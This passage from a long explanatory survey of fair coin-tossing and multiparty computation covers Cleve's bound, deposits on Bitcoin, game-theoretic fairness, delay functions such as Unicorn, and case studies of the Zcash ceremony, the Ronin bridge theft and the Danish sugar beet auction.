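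A cheat who is about to send a message that would make their preferred outcome less likely can quit instead. The other party's default output can't depend on the unsent message, so the cheat avoids that drop in probability. If the default outputs don't follow the probability closely, the cheat can exploit the difference.

The 1993 proof guaranteed an average move of 1/(160√r) at the best time to stop. Amini Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee (2019) raised this to about 1/(2.8√r) in *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing*. They also showed that a majority vote isn't the best way to limit the moves. In a related problem, where a cheat may make one participant choose again, their method needs 625 participants to keep the bias to 1%, while a majority vote needs 1,592.

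The 1993 attack requires the cheat to calculate the probability of heads from the messages so far, which may take an unrealistic amount of computing. The result still applies to every protocol that uses commitments only as sealed boxes, including the majority protocol. Moran and colleagues avoided this result by using oblivious transfer in the preliminary phase, where the messages contain the secret round and the final bit in disguised form. Only a cheat with unrealistic computing power could extract them.

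### Three parties and more

The secret round works less well with three parties. When one of two parties quits, the other announces a stored bit, but when one of three quits, the remaining two have to agree on a bit, and one of them may also be corrupted. They need a fair two-party protocol to do this, so the preliminary phase has to prepare a backup protocol for every pair in every round.

Haitner and Tsfadia (2017), in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*, explain why this reveals the secret round. Suppose Alice and Bob are corrupted and Carol is honest. Alice and Bob hold all the shares for the backup they would use if Carol quit, so they can run it privately at any time. Before the secret round, the backup's default outputs must be a mixture of 0s and 1s, because the result is still undecided. From the secret round onwards, they must all equal the result. Alice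 and Bob can therefore tell when the secret round arrives, and bias the coin by an amount that doesn't shrink as rounds are added.

The method still works when the corrupted parties have only a small majority. *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss with a Dishonest Majority* (2015) gives a protocol with a bias proportional to 1/r when fewer than two thirds of the parties are corrupted. But the bias also grows with the difference between the numbers of corrupted and honest parties. According to Buchbinder and colleagues' formula, the bias is multiplied by 4 when the difference is one, 256 when it is three, and more than 4 billion when it is five.

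For three parties with two corrupted, Haitner and Tsfadia improved the default outputs of the old majority protocol. In the two-party version with 99 equally weighted coins, the first coin moves the probability that heads will win from 50% to either 54% or 46%. Under the old protocol, a cheat who dislikes this coin can quit and bring the probability back to 50%, a gain of 4 percentage points.

In the new protocol, each party receives a backup bit before the coin appears. The backup is heads 54% of the time if the coin will be heads, and 46% of the time if it will be tails. A cheat who quits after seeing the coin now gains nothing, because the other party's backup already depends on the coin.

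The cheat can still quit after seeing its own backup bit, which is a hint about the coin. But a backup of heads raises the probability that heads will win to only 0.54² + 0.46², or 50.3%, so the cheat gains 0.3 percentage points from the hint instead of 4. In general, the gain falls from the size of the move to roughly its square, from order 1/√r to order 1/r. A single coin can matter much more near the end of a close vote, so the full protocol gives the earlier rounds more weight.

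With three parties, the backup is a set of shares that lets the remaining two run a similar protocol with the right probability of heads. Haitner and Tsfadia proved that the bias is at most of order (log r)³/r, and Buchbinder and colleagues lowered this bound to √(log r)/r by analyzing more precisely when a cheating party should quit.

Buchbinder and colleagues also extended the method to more parties by adding random noise to the probability in the backup. With too little noise, the backup reveals the next coin. With too much, its result may be far from the true probability, and the coalition can profit by making a second member quit. The best compromise gets worse as the group grows:

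| Parties, all but one corrupted | Best known bias, leaving out constants and logarithms | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/r | 2 times |
| 3 | 1/r | about 2 times |
| 4 | 1/r^(2/3) | about 2.8 times |
| 5 | 1/r^(4/7) | about 3.4 times |
| Large n | n/√r (majority protocol) | 4 times |

These rates describe what happens as the number of rounds, r, grows large. The theorem for several parties assumes that their number is at most half of log log r, with logarithms in base 2. Taken literally, this condition requires at least 2²⁵⁶ rounds for four parties, so the result matters for theory but doesn't give four people a usable protocol.

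A smaller coalition also makes the problem easier. For a fixed number of parties, *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing* gives a protocol with bias of order (log r)³/r as long as fewer than three quarters of them are corrupted.

### Large groups and weaker assumptions

For large groups, the majority protocol may be close to the best possible. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues proved in *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2018) that a coalition of all but one party can achieve a bias of order 1/√r, apart from logarithmic factors, once the number of parties is at least some fixed power of r, even one as small as r^(1/100). As far as they know, this was the first improvement on Cleve's lower bound.

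Unlike a single cheat, a large coalition can average its members' default outputs to estimate what the remaining honest party would announce. This lets the coalition carry out a version of the 1993 attack with realistic computing power. Beimel and colleagues add random noise to the estimate so that when the coalition quits depends less on which party is honest.

Nobody knows how many parties it takes before a bias near 1/r becomes impossible. For three parties, the best known protocol is within a factor of √(log r) of Cleve's bound. For four or more, the gap is much wider, and no better bounds appear to have been published.

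It is also unclear which cryptographic assumptions the parties need. The majority protocol needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, while all the protocols that improve on it use oblivious transfer. Haitner and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of rounds, a protocol whose bias is smaller than the majority protocol's by a large enough constant factor would give a form of key agreement, in which two strangers agree on a secret over a public line. This form guarantees secrecy only for infinitely many key lengths rather than all, but it seems just as hard to build as the ordinary kind. It remains open whether key agreement is enough to reach a bias of 1/r or whether the parties need oblivious transfer.

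All these lower bounds assume that a cheat has time to compute its default output before the next message is due. Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*. They use delay functions, which take a known minimum time to compute however many processors the cheat has, and prove that n parties can then toss a fair coin even if n − 1 of them are corrupted.

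## 2014–2026: deposits, preferences and slow computation as ways round the impossibility

Cleve's theorem covers every protocol in his model, so getting a fair coin without an honest majority requires changing the model. Since 2014, cryptographers have tried charging parties who quit, guarding only against bias toward results a coalition would like, and making the result so slow to compute that nobody knows it until it is too late to quit.

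### The price of hanging up

Deposits remove the assumption that quitting costs nothing. A party can still use Cleve's quitting strategies to bias the coin as much as before, but it loses money if it does.

Suppose Alice and Bob use Blum's protocol to decide who gets a car worth $10,000, and Bob tosses his own coin if Alice hangs up. Once she knows she has lost, hanging up gives her an even chance of the car, which is worth $5,000 on average. If she has to put down a deposit that Bob keeps when she hangs up, then on average hanging up costs her $1,000 with a $6,000 deposit but still gains her $1,000 with a $4,000 one.

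To set the deposit, Bob has to know how much winning is worth to Alice. If a friend has promised her another $10,000 for winning, hanging up is worth $10,000 on average, and the $6,000 deposit no longer deters her.

Adding rounds doesn't make a smaller deposit safe. In the simpler version of Moran and colleagues' protocol, both parties hold unrelated random bits until a secret round. Suppose Alice wants a 1 and sees a 1 in the next-to-last round and a 0 in the last. She can tell from the change that the last round is the secret one, so the result is 0 and Bob still holds a random bit. Here too, quitting turns a certain loss into an even chance. With 100 rounds, this happens only about once in 400 runs, but the deposit still has to be as large as before to deter her when it does.

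### Lotteries on Bitcoin

Somebody has to hold the deposits and pay them out. A bank or a court could do it, but Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, used a digital currency instead. The computers in the Bitcoin network jointly keep a public list of payments, and a payment can carry conditions that the network checks before anyone can spend the money. Alice can use such conditions to back a sealed secret with a deposit:

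1. She publishes a payment that locks up her deposit. She can get the money back by publishing the secret.
2. She gives Bob a second payment, signed in advance, that transfers the deposit to him but becomes valid only after a deadline.
3. If she opens her seal in time, she recovers the deposit. If she doesn't, Bob collects it.

In the two-player lottery, Alice and Bob each put one coin into a pot, and each seals a random bit and backs it with a deposit of two coins. Alice wins if the bits are equal and Bob wins if they differ, but the winner needs both secrets to claim the pot. If Bob sees that he has lost and refuses to open his seal, Alice can't claim the pot, but she gets his deposit, which is worth the same. Bob then loses three coins instead of one. He had nothing to gain by refusing, since his stake was already gone, so the deposit mainly protects Alice from a spiteful loser.

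With more players, each player's deposit has to compensate every other player for the lost pot. If N players stake one coin each, the pot is N coins, and compensating the other N − 1 players takes a deposit of N(N − 1) coins. Ten players would have to lock up 90 coins each, or 900 in total, to protect a pot of ten. *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2017) introduced a lottery whose deposit stays the same however many people play. *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2017) removed the deposit by arranging the players in a tournament.

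### Deposits for any function

Deposits can also protect computations on private data. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), Bentov and Kumaresan based their method on a simple payment they call claim-or-refund. The sender locks up money, and the receiver can claim it by publishing information that meets a stated condition. If the receiver hasn't done so by a deadline, the sender gets the money back.

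With two parties, the method works roughly like this. Alice and Bob first run a protocol that provides security with abort and gives each of them one share of the result, in a form that exposes false shares. Neither can read the result yet. Then they make two deposits:

1. Alice locks up $100, which Bob can claim by publishing both shares before Friday.
2. Bob locks up $100, which Alice can claim by publishing her share before Thursday.

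Alice publishes her share and takes Bob's $100. Bob can now read the result, and he publishes both shares to take Alice's $100. They finish even, and both know the result. If Bob reads the result and disappears, Alice gets her own deposit back on Friday and keeps his $100. If she never publishes her share, both get refunds and neither learns anything.

Bob must publish both shares to claim Alice's money, so he can't collect until she has published hers, and she won't do that before his deposit is in place. If he needed to publish only his own share, he could take her money without making a deposit.

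Bentov and Kumaresan extended this to n parties, using a number of deposits proportional to n. Each honest party receives an agreed payment if a cheat learns the result and then withholds it. The protocol is still unfair, because the honest parties may never learn the result. Bentov and Kumaresan considered this better than older remedies such as gradual release, in which the honest party has to do extra work and the cheat goes unpunished.

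Whoever enforces the deposits must be trustworthy, too. The players don't need an honest majority among themselves, but Bitcoin is reliable only if honest participants control most of its network's computing power. Bentov and Kumaresan note that their protocols would also work with PayPal or a central bank, which the players would have to trust completely.

Penalties can also leave the result unprotected. Ethereum, another large digital-currency network, produces public random numbers from sealed contributions and penalizes participants who don't open theirs. Bonneau and colleagues point out that the penalties give participants a reason to be honest, but the system still needs an honest majority to guarantee anything about the numbers.

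### When everybody knows who wants what

A couple tossing a coin by phone for a car don't need a deposit, because they can agree that whoever hangs up loses. A second approach builds on this rule. It relaxes Cleve's requirement that nobody can bias the coin in either direction, and allows a coalition to bias it against its own interests.

Each party publicly backs 0 or 1, and scores one point if the coin lands that way and none otherwise. A protocol has game-theoretic fairness if no coalition up to a given size can increase its expected total score by deviating. This is different from fairness in the sense of everybody learning the result.

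Blum's protocol meets the requirement if quitting means losing. If Alice and Bob both follow the protocol, each wins half the time. Quitting can't help Alice, because it forfeits a win and leaves a loss unchanged. Bob doesn't know the result when he guesses, and he loses if he refuses to guess. Neither can win more than half the time unless they can break the seal.

Cleve's theorem still applies to this protocol. Alice can cause a bias of one half, the largest possible, by never sending anything, but then Bob wins every time, so she has no reason to do it.

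### Coalitions with mixed loyalties

With three or more parties, a coalition can include supporters of both results. In *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (2018), Chung, Guo and colleagues found that what kind of fairness is possible then depends on how the parties' preferences split between the two results.

Suppose one party backs 0 and all the others back 1. Each party seals a random bit. The backer of 0 opens its bit first, and then the others open theirs. If any backer of 1 refuses, the result is 0. Otherwise the result is 0 if the number of 1s among the opened bits is even, and 1 if it is odd.

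The lone backer of 0 can quit only while the honest backers' bits are still sealed, so that party can't tell whether quitting would help. A backer of 1 may know the result before opening, but refusing to open can only produce a 0. A coalition of the lone backer and one backer of 1 scores one point whatever happens, and any larger coalition has more members who want a 1 than a 0. The protocol therefore works even if all but one of the parties are corrupted.

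If two parties back each result, a coalition can exploit the same penalty. The two backers of 0 recruit one of the backers of 1 and have that party refuse to open, which makes the result 0. The three then score two points between them every time, instead of an average of 1.5. Chung and colleagues proved that whenever at least two parties back each result, no protocol has game-theoretic fairness against every coalition of up to n − 1 parties, even if corrupted parties can only quit early.

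They also considered two other requirements. One is only that no coalition can make every one of its members better off. This rules out the attack above, because the party that refuses to open loses. A duel satisfies this requirement: two parties who back different results run Blum's protocol for the whole group. The guarantee is weak if coalition members can share their winnings, since two colluding duellists can choose the result for everyone.

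The other requirement is that a coalition must not reduce any honest party's chance of getting the result it backed. This is easy to achieve when one party backs 0, the rest back 1, and corrupted parties can only quit early. The lone backer of 0 picks a random bit and announces it. If that party stays silent, the result is 1, which all the others backed. But a malicious backer can announce 0 every time, and Chung and colleagues proved that no protocol meets this requirement against malicious coalitions of up to n − 1 parties. The standard techniques for turning protocols that survive early quitting into ones that survive any cheating don't preserve this property.

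### How large a coalition can be

Fairness is easier to achieve against smaller coalitions. Wu, Asharov and Shi (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, determined how large a coalition a protocol can tolerate for each division of preferences among the parties. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, give the same thresholds for their own protocol.

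Let n₀ be the number of parties that back the less popular result. If n is at least 3.5n₀, the threshold is n − 1.5n₀, rounded up. Otherwise it is 2n/3 − 5n₀/6, rounded down, plus n₀/2, rounded up. For 100 parties:

| Parties backing the less popular result | Largest coalition the protocol can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 20 | 70 |
| 30 | 56 |
| 40 | 53 |
| 50 | 50 |

Under the ordinary definition of fairness, a coin-toss protocol tolerates at most 49 corrupted parties out of 100. Game-theoretic fairness therefore raises the threshold a lot when nearly all parties prefer the same outcome, but by only one party when their preferences are evenly split.

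A lopsided group is easier to protect because its large coalitions all want the same result. A coalition gains from a 0 only if it contains more backers of 0 than of 1. If only ten parties out of 100 back 0, such a coalition has at most 19 members. Any coalition of more than 20 gains from a 1, so the protocol only has to stop coalitions of that size from pushing the coin towards 1.

### Lying about preferences

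All of this assumes that the parties' true preferences are known. Branco and colleagues give an example with five parties, three of which collude. Two of the three want a 0 and the other wants a 1, but one of the first two claims to want a 1. Cleve's theorem suggests that a coalition this large can push the coin in at least one direction. The protocol prevents it from pushing towards 1, the result most of its members claim to want, which leaves 0, the result most of them actually want.

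Chung and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee game-theoretic fairness for every set of private preferences if malicious parties can misreport theirs. Branco and colleagues avoid this by having an authority sign each party's stated preference before the toss and publish only the totals. If a coalition then deviates, the honest parties receive the result the coalition likes least. Parties can still lie to the authority, but only before they learn what the others want, and a regulator or membership registry may be able to check their claims.

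This brings back a trusted outsider, but only for the preparations. It also depends on the authority recognizing hidden interests. If a party has secretly bet on the opposite result, a penalty based on its stated preference will be useless, or even profitable for that party, although the signature is valid.

Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) designed protocols for coins with more than two sides and for coins that favour one side by an agreed amount. They found that tossing a two-sided coin repeatedly doesn't necessarily give a safe many-sided one. For example, if the first toss narrows four results to two, a party whose preferred result has been eliminated loses nothing by quitting during the second.

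Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let each party assign its own value to each result. They give one protocol that withstands coalitions with more than half of the parties, and another that withstands coalitions with more than half of the total stake. The distinction matters when one large investor and 20 small ones toss a coin, because the number of parties in a coalition is a poor measure of how much they have to gain.

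Groce and Katz applied similar reasoning to computations on private data. They showed that rational parties can compute any function fairly if each would strictly gain from computing it with a trusted party's help. An earlier impossibility result by other researchers involved parties who had no reason to take part even with that help.

### No advantage against unlimited computing power

Blum's protocol and its successors use sealed values, which are secure only if some problem is hard to solve. If Alice could factor Bob's number, she could change what she had sealed. Treating quitters as losers wouldn't help then, because she would never need to quit.

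Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026), in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help*, asked what game-theoretic fairness can achieve without such assumptions. With an honest majority and a broadcast channel, an ordinary fair coin toss is already possible. They proved that once t reaches n/2, no protocol with a bounded number of rounds has game-theoretic fairness against an adversary with unlimited computing power, even with broadcast. The only exception is a group of four parties, three of which back the same result.

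The limits are even stricter without a broadcast channel. Liu-Zhang and colleagues proved that no practical number of rounds is then enough once t reaches n/3, even if the adversary's computing power is limited. The only exception is a group of six in which all but one party back the same result. This second theorem applies only to parties who haven't set up signatures beforehand, since signatures would let them build a broadcast channel.

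So the thresholds in the table above depend on both broadcast and hard computational problems. Relaxing the requirement gives almost nothing beyond one half without a hard problem, and almost nothing beyond one third without broadcast.

### Unicorn

The remaining approach still requires that nobody can bias the coin in either direction, but it drops the assumption that a cheat can compute its default output before its next message is due.

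This takes a delay function. One well-known example starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large product of two primes, and repeats this millions or billions of times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers working together appear to be no faster than one. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, so the function's users must not know them.

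The best-known protocol for tossing coins with a delay function is Unicorn, from *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015), though other researchers had proposed the idea in 1998. Unicorn uses a slow function called Sloth, which computes a long chain of square roots. Checking the answer is much quicker than computing it, because squaring a root is faster than finding one.

Suppose a group wants to draw a lottery, or to choose at random which records auditors will inspect. With Unicorn, it could do this as follows:

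1. Between 11:50 and noon, each party posts a random number on a public board.
2. After noon, the parties combine all the numbers with a hash function, which scrambles them so thoroughly that changing any one of them changes the output unpredictably.
3. Anyone can then run the delay function on the output. This takes an hour, and the answer determines the result.

Suppose Alice controls every party except Bob. She waits until 11:59, reads Bob's number, and can still post any numbers she likes or none. But she would need an hour to compute the result of any of these choices, and she has one minute. Quitting after noon doesn't help her, because Bob has all the numbers and can finish the computation alone.

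In terms of Cleve's proof, Bob's default output if Alice posts nothing may well differ from his default output if she posts her number. She could profit from the difference if she knew both outputs in time to choose whether to post.

### A coin that must contain a delay function

Bonneau and colleagues proved that there is no way to beat Cleve's bound without slow functions, at least when the cheat is an ordinary attacker with limited time in each round. Any protocol that beats the bound by enough already contains a delay function, even if its designers didn't intend to include one.

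Suppose that honest parties always agree in a protocol with r rounds, and that no cheat can achieve a bias of 1/(20r) within the time allowed for each round. With ten rounds, that limit is half a percentage point, compared with the 1.2 points that Cleve's theorem guarantees a cheat with enough time can achieve.

Each of Cleve's strategies depends on a default output. If a cheat could compute all of these outputs quickly and almost always correctly, one of the strategies would work nearly as well as in Cleve's proof, and the bias would exceed the assumed limit. So at least one default output must be hard to compute reliably in time, although an honest party must be able to compute it eventually.

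To turn this task into a delay function, we need a way to generate problems. Bonneau and colleagues generate them by simulating both honest parties up to the relevant round. Each problem consists of the messages so far and one party's private notes, and the answer is that party's default output.

This gives only a weak delay function, since the proof shows just that a fast attacker must fail on at least one problem in 10r⁴, or one in 100,000 with ten rounds. The usual remedy is to set many problems at once and require every answer to be correct. If an attacker solved each problem 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 1,000 problems in a set right only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it failed on only one problem in 100,000, reducing its success rate to 2⁻⁸⁰ would take about 5.5 million problems, so the construction is useful for the theory but far too inefficient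 in practice.

A rigorous proof is harder because the mistakes might not be independent. The proof turns a fast attacker on the whole set into a fast attacker on a single problem, which requires trying many candidate answers and recognizing a correct one. Checking an answer by solving the problem again would take too long, so Bonneau and colleagues change the function to include every intermediate step of the computation in its answer. Many processors can then check all the steps simultaneously, one step each, even though nobody could have produced the steps that quickly.

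### From a delay function back to a coin

Bonneau and colleagues also proved, in the opposite direction, that even a weak delay function lets n parties produce random numbers that nobody can predict or bias when up to n − 1 of the parties are corrupted. In their version of Unicorn, each party posts a problem for the delay function, everybody solves all n problems, and the output is a hash of the answers. The output stays hidden until someone has solved the honest party's problem, even if the others chose theirs maliciously.

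The proof in this direction treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a truly random output for each new input. Real hash functions only resemble one. The 2026 proof by Ball and colleagues does not need such idealizations, so delay functions alone are enough for a fair coin.

With both directions proved, a fair coin without an honest majority exists if and only if delay functions do. The equivalence also means there is little point in looking for an intermediate solution, because a two-party coin that only somewhat improves on Cleve's bound, and on which honest parties only sometimes agree, is enough to build a nearly perfect coin for any number of parties.

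Nobody has proved that delay functions exist. Mathematicians can prove that some tasks take a long time in the worst case, but a delay function must take a long time on almost every input, however many processors an attacker uses. The candidates in use are functions that experts have failed to speed up.

### Clocks, fast computers and waiting

The first drawback of this approach is that the parties need synchronized clocks and a known limit on how long messages take to arrive. Otherwise Bob can't tell whether Alice posted her number before noon or an hour later, after computing the result. An attacker who can delay messages indefinitely has time to finish computing any delay function.

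The parties also have to estimate the speed of the attacker's computer. In the noon example, a machine five times as fast as Bob's needs 12 minutes, which is still too long for the ten-minute window, but a machine ten times as fast needs only six. If Bob posts at 11:52, Alice can try a different number on each of ten such machines and finish by 11:58. For a coin toss, at least one of the ten numbers gives the result she wants 99.9% of the time. The protection therefore fails almost completely once the attacker's machines are fast enough, and nothing on the public board shows that she has cheated.

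Such estimates are hard to make years ahead. In the late 1990s, the inventors of the repeated-squaring puzzle published one they expected to take 35 years to solve. According to Bonneau and colleagues, somebody solved it after 20, using specialized hardware that needed only three years of computing. For a lottery held tomorrow, the parties can allow a generous margin, but a larger margin means a longer wait.

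The third drawback is the delay. A group that needs a random number every few seconds can't wait an hour for each. Some protocols avoid the delay as long as everyone cooperates. In Bicorn, the parties seal their numbers so that anybody can force them open with a slow computation. If everyone opens their own number, the result is available at once. If somebody refuses, the others do the slow computation instead. One uncooperative party can therefore delay the result, but can't change it by refusing.

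The public board may also need honest operators. Bonneau and colleagues replace it with signed messages, which works with n − 1 corrupted parties but takes n rounds. They suggest that in practice it may make sense to run the board with an honest majority and use the delay function only for the random numbers. If operators tamper with a board, others can usually identify who did it, but they can't tell a biased random number from an unbiased one by looking at it.

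a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* reports that Chia, another digital currency, uses a version of Unicorn. But Bonneau and colleagues know of no public source of random numbers in practical use that dispenses with an honest majority altogether.

### Why a fair coin isn't enough

Delay functions don't restore full security for every function. Unicorn works partly because the parties can publish their random numbers, which are of no use until the group combines them. If the inputs are private, Bob can't simply finish the computation alone when Alice leaves.

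Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange signatures on a contract so that neither is bound without the other. A trusted party would check both signatures and hand them over together. Without a trusted party, Alice and Bob exchange messages for r rounds, each sending one message per round. Neither can produce the other's signature before the first message, but both can after the last.

After each message, its recipient has some probability of being able to work out the other party's signature, given enough time. This probability rises from about 0 to 1 over the 2r messages, so at some message it must be at least 1/(2r) higher than at the message before. If the recipient of that message quits then, the probability that they can produce the other's signature while the other can't produce theirs is at least 1/(2r), or 1 in 200 for 100 rounds.

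This cheat can choose when to quit before the protocol begins, and doesn't need to compute anything until the protocol is over. A signature that takes a week to extract is still binding, so a delay function doesn't stop this cheat. It protects a coin toss because the cheat there has to learn the result in time to change it. A deposit could at least compensate the other party, if somebody enforces it and it is worth more than the contract.

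## 2016–2026: thresholds in working systems, and collusion that leaves no trace

A protocol's designer can prove what happens when t parties are corrupted, but the people who run the protocol have to judge how large t might get. They tend to count keys or servers. In three systems described by people who built, ran or watched them, that count was an unreliable guide to how many people or organisations an attacker has to corrupt.

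### Six people and a key nobody should have

Zcash is a digital currency that lets people pay each other privately. Users rely on zero-knowledge proofs to show that their payments are valid, and these proofs depend on public parameters. Anyone who generates the parameters alone also gets a secret key. According to Electric Coin Company's *How To Generate SNARK Parameters Securely*, someone with the key could counterfeit coins but couldn't see anyone's transactions.

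In October 2016, six people therefore generated the parameters together. In a toy version with two participants, they start from 2 and keep only remainders after division by 101. The first secretly picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The second secretly picks 5 and publishes 8⁵, which leaves 44. The public parameter is 44 and the secret key is 3 × 5 = 15, because 2¹⁵ also leaves 44. With numbers of a realistic size, nobody can work back from the parameter to the key, so the key cannot be recovered if either participant destroys their number.

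The real ceremony used a more elaborate protocol. IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* describes two days of relaying data among six stations, one of which was traveling across British Columbia. According to Bitcoin Institute's *Peter Todd's participation in the Zcash trusted setup ceremony* (2016), the key could leak only if all six participants colluded or were compromised. So n was 6 and the threshold for secrecy was 5, the highest possible. But any one participant could have halted the ceremony by refusing to continue.

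The six participants were not fully independent. Zcash's co-founder, Zooko Wilcox, took part and recruited Todd, a Bitcoin developer, through a private Twitter message. Another participant, Edward Snowden, used the name John Dobbertin. Spark's *Trusted setup* reports that Snowden's role became public only in 2022, and until then the public couldn't check that "Dobbertin" was a sixth person. One of the engineers who wrote the ceremony's software also coordinated the event. A flaw in that software could have exposed all six fragments without any collusion.

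Still, a user who doubts five of the participants needs to trust only the sixth, which is a relatively mild assumption. But the threshold does not protect against errors in the mathematics or the code. Wong (2022) recalls in *ZK FAQ* that a mistake later forced Zcash to hold a new ceremony.

### Five signatures in one company's reach

Ronin is a network built by Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine computers, called validators, signed the withdrawal. This rule was meant to guarantee a form of correctness, that nobody could forge a withdrawal by corrupting four or fewer validators.

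On 23 March 2022, an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The attacker compromised one employee, used that person's access to get into the company's systems, and took over all four.

The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle, Axie DAO gave it permission to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later, the attacker found that the permission still worked and used a Sky Mavis server to get the signature.

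An attacker nominally needed to corrupt five of Ronin's nine validators. Because Sky Mavis ran four of them, corrupting Sky Mavis and any one other validator was enough. From November 2021, corrupting Sky Mavis alone was enough, because Axie DAO's validator would sign whatever Sky Mavis's server sent it. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) lists all five private keys as hacked, but also describes the attacker getting the fifth signature through this leftover permission. The attacker didn't need the fifth key to get that signature.

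Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

The company then raised the requirement from five signatures to eight. It had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind. With eight of nine required, two stalled validators are enough to block every withdrawal. The company also blamed the small number of validators and set a long-term goal of more than 100. That diagnosis seems incomplete, because extra validators help only if they have different owners.

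### Three servers with opposing interests

The Danish sugar beet auction of January 2008 had only three parties, but its designers considered the parties' interests more carefully when choosing them. Danish farmers sold their beets to a single processor, Danisco, under contracts they could trade with one another. After the EU cut its support for beet production, many contracts needed to be traded, and an auction was the obvious way to do it.

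It was difficult to decide who should run the auction. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains that a bid reveals a good deal about a farmer's finances and productivity, which Danisco could have exploited when it renegotiated prices. The growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction alone either, because some contracts also served as security for debts that farmers owed Danisco, as ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* notes. An outside consultancy would have been expensive.

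Instead, Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that had developed the technology, each ran one server. Each bidder's computer hid the bid under three random masks. Each server could remove two of the masks but not the third, and calculated a Shamir share of the bid from what it had. The servers then searched 4,000 possible prices for the one at which supply met demand. This took about 12 secure comparisons, because each one halved the range. 1,229 farmers took part, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed owner.

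The protocol kept the bids private as long as no two servers pooled their data, so n was 3 and the threshold was 1. It also assumed semi-honest parties. Bogetoft and colleagues say that none of the three parties seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The parties wanted to avoid being responsible for a lot of sensitive data, and the protocol let them "choose not to know" it.

Danisco and DKS had little reason to conspire, since the bids belonged to DKS's own members. The auction's privacy therefore depended largely on the researchers, who could have exposed every bid by colluding with either one. The researchers had also designed the system that all three servers ran. For the auction, the servers were three laptops on the same local network, and each organisation's representative started the computation with a USB stick and a password.

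| System | Parties | Guarantee | Corrupted parties tolerated | Fewest controllers able to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash ceremony | 6 | Secrecy of the counterfeiting key | 5 | 6, if the software was sound |
| Ronin bridge | 9 | No forged withdrawals | 4 | 1 |
| Sugar beet auction | 3 | Privacy of the bids | 1 | 2, if the software was sound |

The last column comes from listing everyone who can make a key sign or decrypt, with the number of keys each can use, and adding those numbers from the largest down until there are enough keys to sign or decrypt. Ronin had the most keys and the fewest controllers. Lists of coalitions like Hirt and Maurer's can account for shared ownership, but only if whoever draws them up knows about every shared password and leftover permission. A list for Ronin that was right in October 2021 would have been wrong a month later.

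### When nothing goes missing

Ronin's users eventually noticed the theft because their money was gone. If the nine validators had been guarding sealed bids, five of them could have read every bid without anyone noticing.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that enough key holders working together can sell a decryption key that doesn't identify any of them, and so profit without risk.

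This problem gets worse over time. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) examines an earlier scheme in which registrars hold shares that can decrypt people's wills. The registrars are strangers recruited on an open market, they serve for decades, and a buyer can organise and pay for their collusion without any of them having to trust each other or the buyer. The paper proposes giving them shares of something that reveals nothing by itself, so that they gain little by pooling the shares. This is probably the best solution where it's possible, but it doesn't help when the shared secret is itself valuable.

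Otherwise, committee members must stand to lose enough to deter them from colluding, and Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much in *When One Leak Pays Forever*. Suppose any five members of a committee can together read the bids in 1,000 auctions that use the same key, and an early look at each auction is worth $10,000. A single sale of the key is then worth up to $10 million, so five colluders must each stand to lose at least $2 million. With a separate key for each auction, $2,000 each is enough. To get the lower figure, the organisers have to keep the key shares in modules that open only the current auction's bids, and replace those modules after a leak. Labelling the shares with an auction number isn't enough, because the five would still hold the long-term key.

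These figures assume that every sale leads to a penalty. If evidence emerges for only one sale in ten, the fines have to be ten times as large, and if it never emerges, no fine is large enough. So deterrence depends on finding a way to make collusion leave evidence.

### Tracing a share to its seller

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine that Alice has divided a secret among several servers. Trudy offers online to pay each server $100 for its share, disguised so that only her software can use it. If Alice used Shamir's scheme, one server, Bob, can safely accept. Even if Alice gets hold of his share, she can't prove in court that he sold it, because she created the share and could have leaked it herself.

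So Bob's share has to include something Alice doesn't know. In the traceable scheme, Alice and Bob run a two-party computation that gives Bob a random string of bits. Alice receives only a scrambled copy, which lets her recognise the string but not work it out. If she later produces the string, a judge can scramble it, check that the result matches her copy, and conclude that the string came from Bob.

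Extracting Bob's string from Trudy's software takes a clever method, because his share may be encrypted. The combination of his string and a mask chosen by Alice hides each bit of his underlying Shamir share. The combination is 1 if an odd number of positions have a 1 in both the string and the mask, and 0 otherwise. If Bob's string is 101, the masks 100, 010 and 001 give 1, 0 and 1, which are the bits of the string.

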